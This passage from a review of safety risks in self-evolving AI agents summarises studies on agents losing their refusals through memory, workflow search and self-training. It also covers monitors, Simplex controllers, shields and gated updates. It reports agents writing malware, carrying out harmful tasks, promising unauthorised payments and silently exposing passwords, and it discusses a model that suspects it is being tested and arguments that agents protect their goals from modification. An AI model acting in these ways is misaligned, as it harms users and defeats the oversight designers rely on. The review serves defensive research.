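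Researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7% of the time, but this rose to 69% when the instructions asked it to consider safety first. Much of the original failure therefore came from not checking the code.

Shao and colleagues studied workflows using AFlow, a program that searches for the arrangement of steps that scores best on coding problems. It began with a single step, in which the model writes an answer. After 20 rounds, the best workflow had the model write three answers and then choose among them. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although nothing in the new workflow looks dangerous. The choosing step tended to select more detailed answers, so it favoured working malware over refusals.

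Simple arithmetic shows how strong this effect could be. If each answer were a refusal with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the choosing step never picked a refusal when it had an alternative, the workflow would refuse only when all three answers did:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

The calculated figure is close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because real answers to the same request are not independent, but the calculation shows how a workflow can lose most of its refusals without any change in the model.

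Shao and colleagues tried a remedy for each route. For the weights, they used a short period of extra safety training. For memory, they told the agent to treat its records as references, not rules. For the workflow, they added a safety reminder to the choosing step.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (7-billion-weight base model) | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
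| Memory (coding agent) | Refusals of malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (case records) | Unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Every remedy helped, but none restored the original level.

### Safety can fall after harmless experience

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent learns only innocent lessons, unlike one that learns from being praised for an unreasonable refund. Their agents did ordinary tasks on imitation websites or in a simulated household and stored short lessons from them. At each later step, the agent retrieved the three most relevant lessons, but the model's weights never changed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks and measured the attack success rate, the share of those tasks that an agent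 carried out.

The share of harmful tasks carried out rose in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models and three sets of tasks. This consistency is more convincing than any single figure, because some of the rises are small. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, carried out 23 of 100 harmful browser tasks instead of 17.

Stored lessons also make the input longer, and long inputs can themselves make a model less reliable. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and expanded the standing instructions to the same length. They ran this check with agents that went on adding lessons as they worked. The attack success rates on the browser tasks were:

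| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the content of the lessons. However, the longer instructions used in the check also included extra clarifications and constraints, which may have made the agents more careful and hidden some of the effect of length.

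Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the content of the lessons, which describe how to complete tasks but not when to stop. An agent that has learned to find an object, pick it up and switch it on can use the same routine when asked to pour water over an electric clock and turn it on. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless by itself.

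Their annotators also examined cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these cases in the household tests, depending on the model, the lesson had mainly taught the agent to format its commands properly. The agent had been safe before only because its commands didn't work. Some of the measured decline in safety is therefore a gain in competence, though the unsafe actions do the same damage whatever the cause.

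After release, an agent would also meet harmful requests and could learn from them. Zhao and colleagues added experience of 50 harmful tasks to an agent's memory. When the memory held only successful executions, attacks succeeded more and more often. When it included refusals, the rise was much smaller, but the agent completed fewer of its ordinary tasks because it also began refusing harmless requests. A stored refusal is probably as crude a lesson as a stored success, because it records that the agent declined but not exactly what made the request dangerous.

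### Stored information that matters later

An agent's memory can cause harm even if the agent remains as willing to refuse requests as before. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that stores two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a colleague £25,000. The assistant summarises them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, it replies "You will receive £20,000." Both emails are accurate and nobody has attacked the system, but the assistant has promised money that nobody authorised.

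It is hard to measure how such risks grow, because an agent's work changes as its memory fills. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, covering the 20 months up to August 2001. Violations piled up both for this agent and for one without memory, because the company was heading for collapse and its emails were becoming more sensitive. Someone looking only at a simple graph of the violations would have blamed the agent rather than the changing emails.

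They therefore froze copies of the memory at different ages and put the same 40 requests to each copy. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory handled the request safely and the unsafe content came from memory. Violations generally increased as the memory grew. In two simulated offices, agents that searched their whole history had violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while an agent that kept only recent exchanges stayed between about 10% and 20%. The researchers had chosen requests that were likely to cause trouble, so the rates in an ordinary office would be much lower. The trend mostly persisted when they shuffled the order of events in the history.

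The same study includes newer models working as programmers' assistants. Each agent had a note describing a routine that would expose passwords if the agent followed it, among up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. Agents exposed more passwords as harmless notes were added, in all seven combinations of model and software, and no agent ever pointed out the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 worsened the least. GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in 10% of tests on one platform and 30% on another, so testing the model alone would not have shown how often either product exposes them.

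Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*. They explain such cases by looking at what stored information is allowed to influence. Suppose an agent reads on a web page that a certain user wants the fastest option regardless of price. On the page, this is an unverified claim. Once stored in the agent's memory, the same statement becomes a preference that affects later tasks for that user, and in a workflow it can become a rule for everybody's purchases. Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store information from permission to act on it, and argue that success on one task does not justify turning a lesson into a general rule.

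Most of the defences in the survey work at a single point in this process. Some filter what enters memory or what the agent retrieves. Others, such as Progent, limit which tools an agent may use and how, or block a dangerous action as it happens. Blocking an action usually leaves the memory that prompted it in place. Deleting the memory may not be enough either, because the agent may already have built something from it. In SkillJack, an attack the survey describes, a planted behaviour survived in a reusable skill after the records it came from were gone. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether a repaired agent stays repaired once it starts learning again.

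Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *MemEvoBench* that fixed warnings in the instructions, the easiest defence to add, did not adequately protect agents whose memories were filling with misleading material. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had more success with a monitor that inspects the retrieved memories before the agent answers. It caught 97% of violations in a simulated medical office and 98% in a university registrar's office. Its overall scores imply that around half of its alarms were false, so an operator would need to respond to alarms in a way that causes little disruption, such as having the agent answer without memory.

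### How far can tests before release predict later behaviour?

Designers usually test an agent with an empty memory. In the experiment with case records, that test would have found no unsafe answers in models that later gave them most of the time. Designers can do better by first filling the memory with simulated experience, much as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. This would show which memory design is safer. An agent that keeps only recent exchanges is easier to test because its memory is no larger in the tenth month than in the first. But the simulated experience has to resemble what the agent will meet in use. If an event like the rewarded refund happens once in 200 conversations, a simulation of 100 conversations has a 61% chance of missing it.

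Experiments don't support a constant rate of decline in safety, which makes forecasting harder. In Shao and colleagues' self-training runs, safety fell gradually over 200 steps, but in their refund simulation it fell all at once. In most of Zhao and colleagues' online runs, it fell early and then levelled off. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a loss of 1% per generation, too small to notice each time, adds up to 40% after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.6, but it assumes a constant rate.

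Zhao and colleagues' longest run lasted more than 800 steps and used a single model, Qwen3-32B. The attack success rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%, so the share of attacks that failed shrank by only about 6% of its original size. If that share had shrunk by 1% per step, almost none of it would have remained. A "generation" may involve more change than one step, but the run gives no reason to expect a collapse and shows no sign of recovery. Designers can't extend any of these curves to a year with much confidence.

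The studies also use test problems instead of real work, and some of their models are old. Absolute-Zero's Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, and developers have since replaced Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Better models may lose less, since Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the smaller Claude models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started safer than the others on the browser tasks and gained fewer points. But a good score at release doesn't guarantee a good score later. The coding agent that refused 99.4% of malicious requests at release lost more refusals than any other system in Shao and colleagues' study. In their test with case records, the very capable Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily misled.

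Test results are also a reliable guide only if a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Voicing a suspicion doesn't prove that the model acts differently because of it. But long operation could make the problem worse, because an agent with months of notes about real customers may have good evidence that it is no longer in a test, and designers would struggle to fake such notes convincingly.

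### The argument that rational agents protect their goals

Designers might accept changes in a system's behaviour more easily if they could count on its goals to stay the same. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and instrumental goals as steps towards it. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all systems that approximate rational economic behaviour will protect their utility functions from modification.

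Suppose the utility function *U* of a bakery's program is the number of loaves it bakes, and the program could replace *U* with *U*′, the number of cakes. If it keeps *U*, it will bake 2,000 loaves tomorrow. If it switches, it will bake cakes and no loaves. The program has to compare these futures using the function it has now, which counts only loaves, so it keeps *U*. In general, it will refuse to switch whenever

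expected *U* if the goal stays *U* > expected *U* if the goal becomes *U*′

A system that aims at *U* usually has reason to keep that goal, because a future version that aims at *U* will normally achieve more of it than one that aims at something else. Omohundro acknowledges exceptions. For example, if a competitor promised to bake 5,000 extra loaves a day once a bread-baking program changed its goal to baking cakes, the change would produce more loaves.

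Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument and also attributes it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Based on this argument, Bostrom fears that a very powerful system with the goal of making paper clips would never reconsider that goal and would turn everything into paper clips. He also hopes that a system with a good goal would be just as persistent. A guarantee that goals persist would be valuable to designers who plan to leave an adaptive system alone, because they would still know what it was trying to achieve even if its knowledge and methods changed beyond recognition.

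### Totschnig's reply

Totschnig objects that the argument treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. An agent has to understand its goal in terms of what it knows, so learning can change what the goal means to it. Totschnig takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which a machine built to make paper clips considers whether the bent wires it produces would still count as paper clips once it had used up all the paper and all the people. If it concludes that they wouldn't, it will stop long before that point, even though the wording of its goal hasn't changed.

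Totschnig argues that more precise wording doesn't remove the difficulty, because technical terms depend on scientific theories. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. Someone given an old instruction to collect phlogiston, which chemists once believed escaped from burning things, would have to decide whether to give up or work out what its author would have wanted. Bostrom admits that a developing AI might go through scientific upheavals of this kind.

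Totschnig then makes the stronger claim that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are, including that a goal must be justified by some value. It would therefore adopt only goals that it judged valid, and might drop the one its designers had given it. Totschnig concludes that people need not fear a paper-clip machine, but also cannot hope to control a superhuman AI.

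The point about meaning is persuasive. Even if the finality argument is right and an agent never edits its goal, designers can't predict its actions from the goal's wording alone. But reinterpretation can be modest. A delivery robot that learns that a building's "front door" is at the back understands its goal better, in a way its owner would welcome. Totschnig gives historical examples of large shifts in people's understanding but no way to estimate how large an AI's would be.

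The claim about validity is weaker than Totschnig thinks. A system could know that people regard a goal as unjustified without being inclined to abandon it, just as someone can understand the rules of a religion without following them. This understanding would change the goal only if the system already gave weight to having justified goals. Defenders of the view that final goals don't change could then say that having justified goals was always part of the system's final goal, and that it has only corrected an instrumental one.

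The computer scientist Louise Dennis raises a different objection to the finality argument in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). She points out that a rational agent avoids actions that it predicts will change its utility function, but its predictions can be wrong. If each change an agent makes to itself has a 1-in-1,000 chance of accidentally altering its goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 changes is about 37%. This objection doesn't depend on any view about values, and it matters more the longer a system adapts. The designers of AERA seem to have had a related worry, since they prevented the system from changing how its motivations are managed.

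Dennis also doubts that AI systems will be pure maximisers. In some branches of AI, a goal is a condition that the system either meets or doesn't, such as having enough paper clips. Other systems settle for a good enough action because finding the best one would take too long. The finality argument applies less clearly to both kinds of system. But Dennis doesn't agree that an agent must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. An agent with the fixed goal of serving humanity could take up and drop goals such as making paper clips as circumstances required, and most people would probably call it autonomous.

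### Do the experiments bear on the dispute?

Both sides describe agents unlike the ones in the experiments. The finality argument requires an agent with a definite utility function that it can consult when considering changes to itself. Totschnig's argument requires an agent that can ask whether its goals are justified and act on the answer. A language-model agent does not store its goal in a single place. It may have standing instructions to make a profit, it has tendencies from training such as helpfulness and caution, and its notes may add further aims.

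The memory experiments are mainly evidence about learned habits. The weights and the assigned task stayed the same, and the same models gave no unsafe answers without the stored cases. The customer-service agent kept the goal of satisfying customers but pursued it poorly, treating high ratings as a sign of good service and refunds as a way to get them. Its instrumental goals changed, which is consistent with the finality argument.

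Self-training is a harder case because it changes the weights, so deleting notes can't undo it. If a tendency to refuse harmful requests counts as one of a model's values, these models lost part of their values. But the finality argument is about what an agent would choose, and these models did not choose the training method or, as far as the studies report, consider its effect on their refusals. Their loss of caution neither refutes Omohundro nor supports Totschnig, because it came from practice at programming rather than a better understanding of what is worth doing.

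The experiments are a reason not to rely on current agents to preserve their goals. A system that treated its safety rules as part of its final goal, and could foresee losing them, should try to prevent the loss or at least report it. None of the coding assistants in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests reported that it was exposing passwords. The assistants may have given too little weight to the rule against doing so, or failed to notice that they were breaking it, and the tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

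A more direct experiment would let an agent rewrite its own statement of purpose, give it months of varied work, and compare any changes with the reasons it recorded for them. Researchers could then delete its notes to see whether the new purpose remained without them. Even if the agent never changed the statement, its designers would still have to watch its habits, because an agent running a shop could keep the goal of satisfying customers for years while giving away the shop's money.

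## How can adaptation be kept within limits set in advance?

The remedies that Shao and colleagues tried inside their agents restored only part of the caution the agents had lost. Designers can also put limits around the part that learns by placing a simple controller over it, restricting which of its settings may change, or testing every change before it takes effect.

### A trusted controller that takes over

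Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose research department had found a way to improve its product with only small changes to the control program. The last attempt to change that program had stopped production, so the line manager did not want the change. Redundant computers that vote on each command don't solve the problem. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two, those two outvote the third even when a bug in the new version makes them wrong.

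In the Simplex architecture, a complex new controller normally runs the equipment while a monitor tracks how close the equipment is to danger. If the equipment gets too close, a simple controller that engineers trust takes over.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha uses sorting to explain why the complex part of a system doesn't have to be trustworthy. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add or delete any, and then quickly check that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct however bad the fast program is.

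Often nobody can tell whether a machine's command is the right one, but engineers can check whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying it out. Simplex rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the main flight-control software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second, simpler controller can handle. This second controller uses control laws from the older 747.

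Suppose a delivery robot with a learned planner is moving at 2 m/s, its top speed. The trusted controller needs 0.5 seconds to react and can then brake at 1 m/s². With *v* for speed, *t* for reaction time and *b* for braking, the robot needs

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*b* = 2 × 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 3 metres

The trusted controller therefore has to take over by the time an obstacle straight ahead is 3 metres away, whatever the planner proposes. At 2.9 metres the robot hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) also distinguish between states that don't yet break a safety rule and the smaller set of states from which the machine can go on obeying it. The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller before the machine leaves the smaller set.

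This guarantee doesn't depend on the planner. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes, which is a great advantage in a system that adapts. Even if the planner will have changed a hundred times by day 1,000, the designers can say at release that the robot will still stop before it reaches a wall, though they can't predict which route it will take or whether it will make any deliveries.

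The guarantee holds only if the designers can state the danger, the sensors can detect it and the braking model is right. A takeover distance of 3 metres is enough only if the obstacle stands still. The robot takes 2.5 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 2.5 metres in that time, so the takeover would have to happen at 5.5 metres. A laser scanner may miss a glass door altogether. If wear reduces the braking to 0.8 m/s², the robot needs 3.5 metres to stop and will hit an obstacle 3 metres away at about 0.9 m/s. The trusted controller is also fixed, so it can go out of date. A robot that works unattended for years should measure its own braking regularly and increase the takeover distance when the brakes get worse.

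### What takeovers have achieved, and what they cost

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the idea on a wheeled rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. Three zones surrounded the rover. An obstacle in the outermost zone limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the innermost zone triggered a stop, and the network could not resume control until a person had acknowledged it. The team set these speed limits by experiment because the wheels slid on the smooth floor. The safety software stopped the rover in front of a wall when it approached at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

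The team kept the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They considered this safe because the network couldn't command more than 1 m/s. That is reasonable for this rover, but it gives up part of the advantage that Hobbs and colleagues describe. A faster network would require new side zones, so safety at the sides depends on the main controller.

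Unnecessary takeovers can also lead people to remove the protection. US Air Force F-16 fighters carry a system that takes over from the pilot shortly before the aircraft would hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot fainted in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Yet its designers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false alarm. The designers therefore timed the manoeuvre to begin only after an alert pilot would have acted.

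A simple controller that engineers can verify may also perform poorly, or be hard to find. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation, so the backup can be a neural network too. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. The design in that paper retrains the learned controller while the system is running and can give control back to it, which suits a robot with nobody nearby to restart it.

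### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, so it has to try some bad actions to learn that they are bad. A shield prevents the dangerous ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put it. A shield placed before the learner removes unsafe actions from the list of choices. A shield placed after the learner replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one and leaves every other choice alone.

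Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to compute one. The designers first write a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the chance that an action leads to each next state. They also define which states are unsafe. For every action, a program then calculates

risk = sum over next states of (chance of that state × lowest risk achievable from it)

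The shield blocks any action whose risk is above a threshold. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor has a 10% chance of sliding sideways. On a tile next to a pit, a step along the edge has a risk of at least 10%. One row further from the pit, a slide would only take the robot to the edge, and if the safest way back from there has a 5% risk, the step's risk is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. A 1% threshold permits this step, but a 0.1% threshold blocks it and keeps the robot further from the pit. If every available action is above the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky one.

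Pranger and Könighofer trained simulated agents on a grid with slippery tiles and lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% rarely fell into the lava and earned high rewards early. An unshielded agent also learned to do the task reasonably well, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. On a second grid, a shielded agent learned to reach its goal and avoid a patrolling opponent, while an unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent.

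The grids had to be small because the software works through every state individually. A situation with ten features, each with ten possible values, has ten billion states. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge this limit, and also say that few researchers have used shields so far, partly because writing the model takes expertise and a lot of work.

Risk can accumulate over long operation because the threshold applies to one action at a time. If a robot takes 1,000 steps that each carry an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. A threshold of zero avoids this when a completely safe action exists. But as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) observes, when chance plays a part, even the safest available action may carry some risk.

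Training with a shield can also make an agent less safe once the shield is removed. In most of the experiments in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one. An agent whose dangerous actions are always blocked doesn't experience their consequences. Penalizing agents for blocked actions didn't solve the problem. Designers who train a system with a shield should therefore plan to keep using it.

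### Limits on what may change

*Software Engineering for Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (Gerasimou, Vogel and Diaconescu, 2019) distinguishes between adapting a system's behaviour, its parameters and its architecture. Designers can fix the architecture and leave a few parameters adjustable within set ranges. The rule-based program in AutoVend adapted in roughly this way. Caps on a controller's gain follow the same principle.

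The limit can apply to the output instead of the parameters. Hobbs and colleagues describe clamping, which cuts off anything outside the permitted range:

actual command = max(−1, min(1, proposed command))

The rover's network had a smoother limit built into its last step, a mathematical function whose value always lies between −1 and 1, so no amount of further training could have made it output a speed above 1 m/s.

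Limits on separate parameters guarantee less than they seem to. Suppose the delivery robot may raise its speed to 2 m/s and may shorten the distance at which it brakes to 1 metre. Each setting is safe with a suitable value of the other, since the robot can stop within 1 metre from 1 m/s. Together they cause a collision, so the designers have to limit the combination:

braking distance setting ≥ 0.5*v* + *v*²/2

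Testing every combination of the parameters' highest and lowest values soon becomes impractical. Three adjustable parameters have eight such combinations, ten have 1,024, and 100 have about 10³⁰, and these tests still leave out all the values in between. This method therefore suits a controller with a few settings much better than a neural network with millions of weights.

Limits keep a system from using the best value when that value lies outside the permitted range. Perseverance could not drive itself for two months because the ground was steeper than its software allowed. Limits also don't prevent harm inside the range, since a robot moving at a permitted speed can still block a fire exit. But they can help reveal problems. If the bakery's till counts every customer twice and the program may order at most 2,500 loaves, the order will rise to 2,500 and stay there. An operator who sees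 a setting stuck at its limit for a week has good reason to look for a fault or a change in the world.

### Testing each change

A gated update lets the system propose a change but not adopt it immediately. Suppose one robot in a fleet of 1,000 has learned a faster way to take corners. Software first tests the new method on recorded cases, including rare and dangerous ones. If the method passes, ten robots use it for a month while the others keep the old one. If those ten do no worse than the others, more robots get the new method; otherwise, the software restores the old one.

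Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, apply this to communication networks, where a bad configuration can cut off customers. An update that improves one measure may make the system worse in cases it used to handle well. They want evidence that, after an update, old procedures still work, the system still blocks unsafe proposals, and the record of its actions is complete. They also want to know how the system detects failures, whether rollback succeeds and how long recovery takes. They say the system should operate with less autonomy until someone has corrected and revalidated a faulty update. They call adaptation that can neither preserve autonomy nor safely lower it "an unbounded change to the assurance envelope". The envelope is the set of conditions under which earlier tests justified letting the system act.

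A change to a network's learned model or to an agent's workflow should be tested before it takes effect, because the earlier tests were of a different system. This requirement would be too strict for a setting that moves within a range the designers have already tested. The two methods work well together if the system can adjust freely within that range and any other change has to pass new tests first.

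How much a gate guarantees depends on how many cases it tests. If an update causes a failure in 1% of cases, a test with 300 independent cases has a 95% chance of showing at least one. A month's trial on ten robots gives 300 robot-days, so it has about the same chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100 robot-days. The fault would cause about three failures during the trial, compared with about 300 in a month on the whole fleet.

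A system that keeps proposing changes will eventually get a bad one through. A gate that stops 95% of harmful updates lets through about five of every hundred harmful updates the system proposes. Small losses can also accumulate. If the gate accepts any version that scores at most one percentage point below the previous one, 20 updates could lower the score by 20 points without any being rejected. The gate would prevent this if it also compared each candidate with the version at release. But the recorded cases it uses also age, and a gate that relies on cases from last year's customers may reject a change that this year's customers need.

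Rollback restores the software but can't reverse a payment or unsend an email. It may also miss whatever a self-evolving agent has already built from a bad note. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path proves that an attack works, whereas proving recovery requires covering every place where the bad information might become active again. The safest arrangement is to keep a complete copy of the earlier system, including its memory, and accept the loss of whatever the system has learned since.

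A gate also needs somebody or something to judge from the results whether an update is good. If software can do this, the system can go on adapting without its designers, but if only the designers can, the system depends on them for every change.

### How often must someone look?

Some changes are too small or too frequent to test one by one, so someone has to inspect the system from time to time. Suppose a setting wanders at random with variance 0.01 a day and may stray by at most 1 from its starting value. After *t* days its variance is 0.01*t*, so its typical deviation is 0.1√*t*. If the deviations follow a bell curve, the chance of finding the setting outside its range is 5% when the limit is 1.96 typical deviations away:

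1 = 1.96 × 0.1√*t*, so *t* ≈ 26 days

This is the same calculation that produced the 26-day figure for the fixed bakery program, except that here the system drifts instead of the environment. Halving the permitted deviation cuts the interval to a quarter, about six and a half days.

The setting may also have left the range and come back before day 26. If it moves continuously, the chance that it has been outside at some point by then is about 10%, and keeping that chance to 5% requires an inspection every 20 days. Both figures assume that the inspector resets the setting each time. If the inspector instead leaves it at 0.8, the chance of finding it outside the range reaches 5% after a day and a half.

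All these intervals are too long if change comes in jumps. Suppose the setting usually stays still, but has a 1-in-121 chance each day of jumping by 1.1 in either direction. The variance is still 0.01 a day, because 1.1²/121 = 0.01, but a single jump now takes the setting out of its range. The chance that it has jumped reaches 5% after six days and 19% after 26. With gradual wandering, the chance that the setting is out of range after six days would be less than 1 in 20,000.

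Jumps also give no warning. An inspector who sees a gradually wandering setting at 0.6 knows it needs attention, but one who looks the day before a jump sees nothing wrong. The customer-service agent changed in this way when its safety collapsed after it learned from one rewarded refund. For such systems, it is better to inspect after an event, such as a new rule in the agent's notes, than on a fixed date. Designers can also limit how far a setting may move in a day, which turns a jump into a gradual change that an inspector has time to notice.

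### Language-model agents

A limit such as distance from a wall can be measured, but whether a refund is reasonable is a matter of judgement. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this difficulty even in vehicles and drones that contain language models or similar large models. An instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context. Some properties are also impossible to monitor, because they depend on future behaviour or hidden conditions, or take too long to check. Zheng and colleagues propose using Simplex so that the model suggests actions and a monitor decides whether to allow them. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test a finished system.

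A numerical limit can often replace part of a judgement. For example, a shop can allow its agent to refund at most $50 a day. The agent may still grant every refund wrongly, but the loss can't exceed $18,250 a year. Where a numerical limit won't work, the monitor usually has to be another model, which can't guarantee that it will catch every violation. The monitor in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' simulated medical office caught 97% of violations. At that rate, it would still miss about 11 a year if the agent attempted one a day. The monitor may also share the agent's weaknesses, as the manager in Anthropic's shop did.

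A safe fallback is also harder to find for a shop than for a robot, which can just stop, because a shop that stops ordering will run out of stock. AutoVend's rule-based program might serve as the trusted controller for an agent that manages vending machines, but Shi and colleagues compared the two without combining them.

The most developed attempts keep the language model away from the final step. Confucius, a system for managing networks, turns an engineer's request into a sequence of established procedures and checks the sequence before carrying out anything that might change the network. Zhang and colleagues report that it has been in real use for two years and supports more than 60 applications. This shows that engineers find the arrangement practical, but not how many harmful changes the checks have stopped. OSS-GPT, an experimental system, plans operations by itself but needs a person's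 approval to create, change or delete a service. Other designs have a language model write out a problem for a conventional solver. Tests of these designs found that the text has to be more than plausible, since the solver must be able to run it and the result must match the engineer's request.

These systems limit what an agent does more than how it changes. Zhang and colleagues rate 18 recent systems for adaptability, and 17 are static or change only through settings and procedures that people maintain. The exception, NetKeeper, updates network configurations through reinforcement learning, and a language model plays at most a small part in it. There is therefore good evidence that engineers can put a language model behind a gate, but very little evidence about gates for language-model agents that rewrite themselves.

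Chen and colleagues suggest how such a gate could work. It scores how useful a proposed update is and separately checks whether the agent is allowed to adopt it. The agent can also reject the update or quarantine it. A lesson that refunds earn high ratings would score well on usefulness but fail the second check if it conflicted with the shop's policy.

Even a small gate could catch the largest changes, such as the fall to 54.4% in how often Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused malicious requests. If the results were independent, the changed agent would have only a 0.2% chance of refusing ten such requests in a row, so a ten-request test would almost certainly have exposed the problem. Slow changes are much harder to catch. A gate would need about 2,000 requests for each version to have just a 50% chance of detecting a rise in successful attacks from 52% to 55%.

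### Do limits remove the benefit of adapting?

Designers choose the limits at release based on what they know then, so the limits are most likely to be wrong in the new conditions that adaptation was supposed to help with.

This objection is only partly right, because it takes less foresight to say what a system must avoid than what it should do. The rule about stopping distance doesn't restrict what the robot learns about routes, lifts or customers. The bakery's cap of 2,500 loaves would rarely matter, even on day 1,000. The objection is much stronger when conditions move outside the limits and stay there, as they did for Perseverance on steep ground.

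The usual reply is that designers can start with tight limits and widen them as evidence accumulates. Sha and colleagues suggested in 1995 that engineers could reduce the checks on a new component as its risk fell. Zhang and colleagues describe five levels of authority. At the lowest, people select and approve every important action. At the second, the system proposes actions for people to approve. At the third, it handles routine tasks alone and refers unusual ones to people. The two highest levels give it broad freedom within stated constraints. An agent in a shop might start by proposing refunds, then grant those under $10 itself, and later those under $50.

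When a trusted controller can take over from a learned planner, a year without accidents may mean that the planner is safe, or that the controller took over 200 times. Designers should therefore count takeovers as well as accidents, and look at what the planner proposed before each takeover.

Adaptation also makes evidence go out of date. If a robot makes 300 independent deliveries without a failure, its designers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. Zhang and colleagues say the case for greater autonomy needs rechecking whenever models or procedures change. A robot that makes 300 deliveries a month and changes substantially every month never has more than 300 that are relevant to its current version. However long it runs, its own record can't show, with the same confidence, that its failure rate is much below 1%.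 To justify giving it more authority than that allows, its designers would have to let it change less often or pool its record with those of other robots running the same version.

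## What do regulators require of systems that change after release, and who answers for them?

A company that wants to sell a medical device or install new software on an aircraft has to show that the product is safe, and its evidence is about the version it tested. If the product keeps changing, that evidence gradually stops applying, so regulators have to decide how much change an approval covers.

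### A plan for changing a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A manufacturer that wants to make a significant change normally has to apply again. Since Congress amended the law in 2022, the manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

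The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, whether people or software will carry it out, and whether every device will get the same version.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria set beforehand and deliver the update.
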